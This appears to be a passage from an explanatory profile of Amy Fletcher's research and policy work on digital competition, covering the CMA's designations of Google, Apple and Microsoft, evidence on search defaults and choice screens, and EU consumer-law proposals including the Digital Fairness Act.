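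Fletcher answered that Amazon would have to say which part of the bill would do this. The rules would apply only to the largest platforms, and only to the parts of their business where they had entrenched market power. As far as she knew, nothing in the bill would prevent the shops. Her answer seems right for the shops, because a new grocery store has little to do with any activity in which Amazon might be designated. It is less convincing for a new feature in a product the CMA already regulates, such as Google's AI search results.

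Furman replied by questioning the kind of innovation, asking whether start-ups were trying to become the next Google or to be bought by Google. He thought more competition would also push the large platforms to innovate.

Neither side had much evidence on the size of these effects. When the MP Andy Carter asked Fletcher what the reforms would be worth to the British economy, she said she knew of no specific work on it and suspected that most estimates would be "pretty back-of-the-envelope". The three witnesses had also written the proposals they were defending, and the firms that told them about barriers to innovation stood to gain from the new rules. Their accounts help identify the barriers but don't show how much innovation the law would produce.

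### Does the CMA have too much discretion?

The Act leaves the detailed rules to the CMA, so much depends on who runs it, as Furman acknowledged at the hearing. The Conservative MP Jerome Mayhew asked whether such decisions were political and needed more political accountability. Fletcher said she understood the concern, but that the CMA took its responsibilities seriously and already answered to the government on strategy, though not on individual cases. She said that judicial review was "not a walk in the park" and worried that too much political intervention would make the rules less certain for investors. She was on the CMA's board at the time, which is a reason to give less weight to her assurance about its conduct.

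Marsden, a former CMA inquiry chair, worried instead about the requirement that the CMA look at least five years ahead when designating a firm. He thought firms could exploit this by overwhelming the CMA with evidence about future innovations, and would have preferred two or three years.

The decision-makers are also closer to the CMA's management than the independent groups that decide on mergers after a full inquiry. Of the five in the Google search case, two were CMA executives, two were non-executive directors and one came from the independent panel. For ordinary antitrust cases, the Furman review had recommended narrower appeals together with more independent decision-makers.

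Ministers have since shown that they can influence the CMA without changing the Act. In January 2025, three weeks after the new regime began, the government replaced the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, as part of its push for economic growth. His successor, Doug Gurr, had previously run Amazon's UK business.

### Designations and AI products by December 2026

The CMA has made three designations, all in October 2025, and has proposed a fourth. Fletcher left the board a year before the regime came into force, so she had no vote on any of them.

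| Firm and activity | Status | What has followed |
|---|---|---|
| Google: search and search advertising | Designated | Three conduct requirements in June 2026 and a proposal for a fourth, on users' choice of search service |
| Google: mobile platform | Designated until October 2030 | Voluntary commitments and a proposed rule on links to outside transactions |
| Apple: mobile platform | Designated | Voluntary commitments |
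| Microsoft: business software | Designation proposed on 16 October 2026 | Final decision due by 13 February 2027 |

The proposed rule on Google's mobile platform, which concerns apps that send customers elsewhere to pay, was still undecided in early November, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Designates Google’s Mobile Platform for Five Years* (2026). It partly overlaps with the app developers' claim, because a developer that can take payments elsewhere may be able to avoid some of Google's commission. The CMA has not designated Amazon, but Amazon and Microsoft agreed to reduce the fees for moving data out of their cloud services after talks with the CMA, as the law firm Slaughter and May's *CMA announces actions on business software and cloud services* reports.

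The Google search designation covers AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results, and AI Mode, which answers questions in a conversation. It does not cover Google's AI assistant, Gemini, although the CMA is keeping this under review.

Under the publisher requirement of 3 June 2026, publishers can stop Google from using their search content in AI features or to fine-tune its models, and Google has to credit them with clear links in AI-generated results. The CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026) adds that Google must give publishers figures on how users engage with their content in these features. The CMA expects the opt-out to help publishers negotiate payment. Whether it does may depend on how many publishers opt out, because Google can more easily do without one newspaper than without most of them.

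In September the CMA (2026) proposed that Android and Chrome users should choose a search service when they first use the product and get a reminder every year. The options could include AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Perplexity, so the CMA would be treating assistants as competitors to Google search even though Gemini is outside the designation. It planned to decide by the end of the year. The CMA published the responses to its proposal on 26 October and was still analysing them (*Google's general search services*, 2026).

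The Microsoft case could bring Copilot, a workplace AI assistant, under the regime. Ingham (2026) reports in *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal* that the CMA is examining whether Microsoft puts customers off buying alternatives by selling Word, Excel, Teams and Copilot in one package. The CMA is also examining whether other AI companies can compete with Copilot on equal terms. Microsoft disagrees with the proposal and says that all its products, including Copilot, work alongside competing services. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026), updated on 2 December, shows that the consultation has closed and that the CMA has yet to decide.

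## Online choice, consumer law and AI

Fletcher's main research argument is that the way a phone or website presents a choice can protect a dominant firm, even if users are free to go elsewhere. This presentation, which economists call choice architecture, includes which option is preselected, the order of the options and the number of steps needed to change a setting. She also argues that companies and regulators should test remedies on real users, because people's responses to a new design are hard to predict.

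The argument extends the OFT economists' 2010 paper on behavioural economics to the largest digital platforms. Fletcher applied it to the DMA in a sole-authored article in Competition Policy International's *Behavioral Economics* (2022). Her name is also on the foreword to the CMA's *Online choice architecture discussion paper*, which dates from when she was the CMA's Senior Independent Director. She co-wrote most of the later work.

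### How a default search engine keeps its users

Suppose a new phone comes with Google as its search engine, but its owner would prefer a rival that shows fewer adverts. Antonio Rangel, a Caltech professor who testified for the US Department of Justice in its case against Google, described what switching involves. The owner has to know that other search engines exist and that her phone lets her switch. She then has to work out which one she would like better, find the right setting and change it, which people tend to put off. She may also take the default as a recommendation and never try to switch.

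Fletcher and seven co-authors, including Jacques Crémer and Fiona Scott Morton, discussed this testimony in a ProMarket article on what the case had revealed about defaults. They wrote it after the trial in autumn 2023 but before the ruling. Google apparently paid Apple more than $18 billion a year to be the default search engine on the iPhone, about 36 per cent of the search advertising revenue earned on Apple devices. Fletcher and her co-authors found it hard to explain why Google would pay so much unless defaults strongly affected what people used.

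They also compared how popular the same product is where it is the default and where it is not:

| Product | Share where it is the default | Share where it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Bing, by browser | Over 50% on Internet Explorer, nearly 80% on Edge | Below 5% on Chrome, Firefox and Safari |
| Google Maps, by phone | 59% of Android users | 22% of Apple users |
| Google Search, EU phones in 2017 | 90 to 100% of searches on Android | 10 to 20% on Windows Mobile |

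These comparisons probably overstate the effect. Someone who has installed Chrome on a Windows computer may already like Google's products, and would perhaps have used Google Search anyway. Michael Whinston, an MIT economist who also testified for the Department of Justice, estimated that Google would lose as much as 33 per cent of all searches if its rivals had the default position.

The simplest remedy the co-authors considered was ending Google's exclusive deals, but they expected Google to win most auctions for default status anyway. Banning it from bidding would leave some people with a search engine they liked less. The court could instead require Google to offer users a choice of search engine, or to share data on searches and clicks so that rivals could improve their results. If such rules were not enough, the court could move Google's index of the web into an independent non-profit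 body that would charge every search engine for access.

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google was an illegal monopolist. *Google Search Antitrust Ruling is a Triumph for Behavioral Economics* (Arnao, 2024) explains that the ruling relied on evidence about defaults. In September 2025 Mehta barred exclusive deals and ordered Google to share some data, but he let it keep paying for defaults and did not require choice screens.

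Fletcher disclosed in the ProMarket article that she had consulted on litigation against Google, though not about search defaults. The article gave readers more information about her consulting than her CERRE profile did.

### What a choice screen changes, and how to measure it

A choice screen asks the phone's owner to pick a search engine from a list, either during setup or when she first opens the browser. No option is preselected, and she no longer has to know that the setting exists or find it. But she still cannot judge a search engine she has never used, so she may well pick the name she knows.

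Another ProMarket article describes the ideal experiment. Researchers would make half of a large group choose an app and give everyone else one at random. In an invented example with 10,000 people, 5,000 choose a search engine, 2,500 get Google and 2,500 get a rival, and all are free to switch. Three months later, 80 per cent of the people who chose use Google, compared with 95 per cent of those given Google and 45 per cent of those given the rival. Because the defaults were assigned at random, people's tastes cannot explain the 50-point gap between the last two groups. In this example, replacing a Google default with a choice screen would lower Google's share by 15 points.

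In *Implications of behavioural economics for the pro-competitive regulation of digital platforms* (2024), Fletcher and Zita Vasas, an economist at the consultancy Compass Lexecon, compare methods of testing platform designs. Field trials, in which a platform shows different designs to different users, are the most realistic, but usually only the platform can run them and outsiders cannot easily check the results. Anyone can run an online laboratory experiment, but paid participants may think harder about the choice than they would at home. Surveys help narrow down the designs to test, but people often don't do what they say they will.

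Most of the published results come from laboratory experiments, and the effects are mostly small. In 2020 the search engine DuckDuckGo found that moving Google to the fourth screen of a list cut the share of people choosing it by 5 percentage points, from 80.8 per cent. A similar experiment for the European consumer body BEUC in 2023 showed a drop of 2.1 points, but its statistical significance was not reported. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found that browsers on phones lost 5 to 8 points when they were not first in the list, but giving people more information made no significant difference. DuckDuckGo and Mozilla both compete with Google, so they had an interest in the results.

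Decarolis and colleagues (2023), whose study Fletcher and Vasas summarise, measured how authorities' interventions affected Google's share of searches, using other countries as the comparison group. Choice screens reduced that share by 2 percentage points in the European Economic Area and 7 in Russia. In Turkey, where the authority instead banned Google from requiring phone makers to make it the default, the share fell by 12 points. Russia and Turkey also had a popular alternative, Yandex.

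In the ProMarket article, Fletcher and her co-authors wrote that the choice screen in Russia had reduced Google's share from over 60 per cent to around 40, a drop of about 20 points. Later in the article, they put the effect of choice screens at 2 to 7 points. The figures may cover different periods, but part of the larger fall could have happened without a choice screen.

### The Digital Markets Act's rules on choice

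The DMA requires gatekeepers to offer choice screens for some services, make defaults easy to change, let people install other companies' app stores, and ask for consent before using personal data in certain ways. Compliance must be effective, and gatekeepers may not use interface design to undermine it, for example by hiding the button for a choice they have to offer.

In a sole-authored 2024 article, Fletcher proposed that gatekeepers design these choices using a framework called "attend, access, assess, act". The last three steps come from the 2010 paper. "Attend" precedes them because users must first think about whether they want, for example, a rival app store. A frightening warning about a safe app could put users off at the "assess" step, even if the rest of the process is well designed.

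Fletcher and Vasas argue that gatekeepers should have to show that they have tested their designs, and that the Commission should oversee the testing. They accept that the Commission may not be able to rely much on trials that a gatekeeper designs and runs itself. In a companion article, they distinguish habits that people have anyway from biases that a company deliberately exploits. They expect the DMA to do more about the exploitation than the habits, since there is a limit to how far a gatekeeper can be expected to push people towards a rival.

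How far regulation should steer users towards rivals is partly an ethical question. A choice screen that made Google hard to find might do the most for competition, but it would also frustrate people who prefer Google. Fletcher's 2024 article treats this loss of autonomy as the main limit on what the DMA can reasonably require.

### The objection that the effects are small

Fletcher and Vasas ask whether this is worth the effort, since only the order of the options has a clear and robust effect, and even that is fairly small. The International Center for Law & Economics objected more forcefully in its response to the CMA's plans for Google search. It argued that Microsoft's browser ballot and the Android choice screen had had "modest and short-lived effects", and that repeated prompts would waste the time of millions of people who already knew what they wanted.

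Fletcher and Vasas reply that a few points of market share matter much more to a small search engine than to Google. If Google falls from 90 to 88 per cent and a rival rises from 2 to 4, the rival has twice as many searches to learn from. Its results could then improve and attract more users. They also think platforms could find better designs than outside researchers have, and that choice screens could help a future challenger, such as a search engine that uses AI in a new way.

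The arithmetic is right, but the rest of the reply depends on how much a rival's results improve with more data. The ProMarket article concedes that nobody has measured this. The rival would also have to keep its new users, which is doubtful if the effects of a choice screen fade. In January 2026, *Competition by Design*, an experimental study of people's actual searches, still described the evidence that such remedies can reshape markets as limited. The reply is therefore a good reason to try choice screens and measure the results over several years, but it doesn't show that they will work.

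### Addictive design and personalised advertising

Choice architecture can also harm consumers directly, whether or not it protects a dominant firm. Fletcher and Christoph Busch, a law professor at the University of Osnabrück, wrote *Harmful Online Choice Architecture* (May 2024) for CERRE to inform the Commission's review of EU consumer law. One of their concerns was design that adapts to each person. For example, a shop might learn that one customer responds to countdown clocks and another to messages that only two items are left. They saw a case for relatively strong rules on automated design of this kind.

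The Commission's review, published in October 2024, estimated that the problems it had found cost consumers at least €7.9 billion a year. In *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age*, Busch, Fletcher and Ledger (2026) recommended that rules under the planned Digital Fairness Act (DFA) depend on the risk. A monthly box of groceries, which reminds customers that they are paying for it, would face lighter rules than a streaming subscription they might forget.

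They took the same approach to addictive design, such as videos that play automatically and feeds that never end. They opposed banning most of these features because many people use them without harm, and some can be useful. Daily streaks, for example, can keep people on a game for too long but might also help them learn a language. They proposed a rule for features that are persuasive, are mainly meant to keep people engaged, and create a risk of overuse or compulsive habits. Companies would have to give users controls over these features and set suitable defaults.

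A safe default could turn off a feature, silence notifications at night or limit an app to 15 minutes a day. The authors thought the case for such defaults was particularly strong for children, perhaps with a parent's consent needed to change them. They were more hesitant about defaults for adults, because most adults would keep whatever limit they were given, even if it was too strict. But they acknowledged that the people who most need controls may never turn them on. One solution they suggested was to let adults name someone who has to approve any extra time.

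Busch and colleagues recommended a simple opt-out from personalised adverts, perhaps through a standard "privacy button". They also wanted to ban adverts that exploit a person's vulnerabilities, including temporary ones such as fear or stress. An advertiser could still show running shoes to a runner, but could not target someone with a loan advert because their recent activity suggested panic about money.

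Apple, Snapchat, Temu, Tencent and TikTok were among the CERRE members that gave the project support or input. CERRE says that the authors worked with strict academic independence and that the members bear no responsibility for the contents. Their involvement still matters because the report discusses EU investigations of TikTok and Temu and argues against banning most of the features that make such apps engaging. It also recommends that phones and games consoles provide the controls on time and spending, and that app developers be able to rely on those controls to comply. That would suit many app companies but could mean more work for Apple. But several of the report's recommendations would restrict the supporters' businesses.

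### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission proposed the DFA on 11 November 2026, according to its *Commission strengthens consumer protection laws, making them fit for the digital age* (2026). It is not yet law, and the European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions on it. It would replace the EU's main directive on unfair commercial practices and let the Commission fine companies up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover for some infringements, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

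The proposed Digital Fairness Act (DFA) matches some of the CERRE recommendations. Platforms are already banned from using sensitive data, or profiles of children, to target adverts, and the DFA would extend these bans to all traders. It would also add an off switch for addictive features (Stanciuc 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*). Fernandes and Palumbo point out that the DFA and a separate proposal on children, the KIDS Act, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions (2026, *From Buzzword to Legal Category*).

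Other parts of the proposal differ from the CERRE report. The article on advertising has no general ban on exploiting vulnerabilities, although the option preferred in the Commission's impact assessment included one. Busch, Fletcher and Ledger had advised against dealing with addictive design by widening the legal concept of a "transactional decision", because of possible side effects. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal nevertheless makes clear that continuing to use a service counts as such a decision. The matches are weak evidence of the CERRE report's influence, since the Commission was already considering many of the same measures when the report was written.

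Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the proposal leaves too much of the work to users. The criticism also applies to the CERRE authors' preference for controls and opt-outs, especially for adults. Fletcher's research on defaults suggests that many people will not use an off switch.

### AI in Fletcher's work

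Fletcher's published comments on AI are mostly short passages in work on other subjects. The most practical ones are about customer service, where companies are replacing call-centre staff with chatbots and AI agents. Busch and colleagues thought a chatbot could be convenient for simple questions, but that customers with complicated problems were in principle justified in wanting to deal with a person. EU law already gives customers the right to do so for financial contracts made at a distance.

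The Commission was considering a wider right, and the authors asked whether companies would have to staff a phone line day and night or could let a chatbot answer first. To protect small firms, they suggested limiting the right to contracts above a certain value. This would help someone disputing a €2,000 holiday, but perhaps not someone trying to cancel a €5 subscription.

The same report considers whether the EU's AI Act already deals with addictive design. The Act bans some AI systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities in harmful ways. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a companion app that makes its users emotionally dependent. But the authors conclude that the Act leaves a gap, because it covers only design that uses AI and it is not yet clear how the ban will be interpreted and enforced.

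Fletcher and Vasas warn that bad choice architecture could hold back competition between AI products, and that AI could make manipulative design much more powerful. They also think AI could produce new rivals to Google. The ProMarket article makes a similar point about generative AI, but adds that a new rival can succeed only if it can reach customers. None of these publications discusses catastrophic risks from AI.

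In 2019 the Furman review treated AI mainly as something for the authorities to monitor. Its argument that data favours large firms also applies to machine learning. Pricing algorithms raise a different problem, because competing sellers' software might learn to keep prices high without the sellers agreeing to do so. In 2023 Furman, giving his own view, said that AI was entrenching the incumbents. Fletcher and her co-authors wrote more hopefully about AI challengers in 2024.

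The University of East Anglia's *Beyond the horizon* describes a research project on the "human-friendly deployment" of AI. Fletcher is a co-investigator on the university's nine-person team, which Sean Ennis leads. The project runs from January 2025 to December 2027, with £431,995 from the EU's Horizon Europe programme. Her role in the project doesn't indicate her views on the subject.

Policymakers are now considering AI agents that shop or sign contracts for people. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, the DFA proposal covers these agents, but Sibony and colleagues leave open whether it would protect consumers well enough. Busch wrote *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, which CERRE published in July 2026, without Fletcher, and the CMA has also worked on the subject this year. An agent may be unaffected by a countdown clock, but its developer can still decide which shops it checks first.
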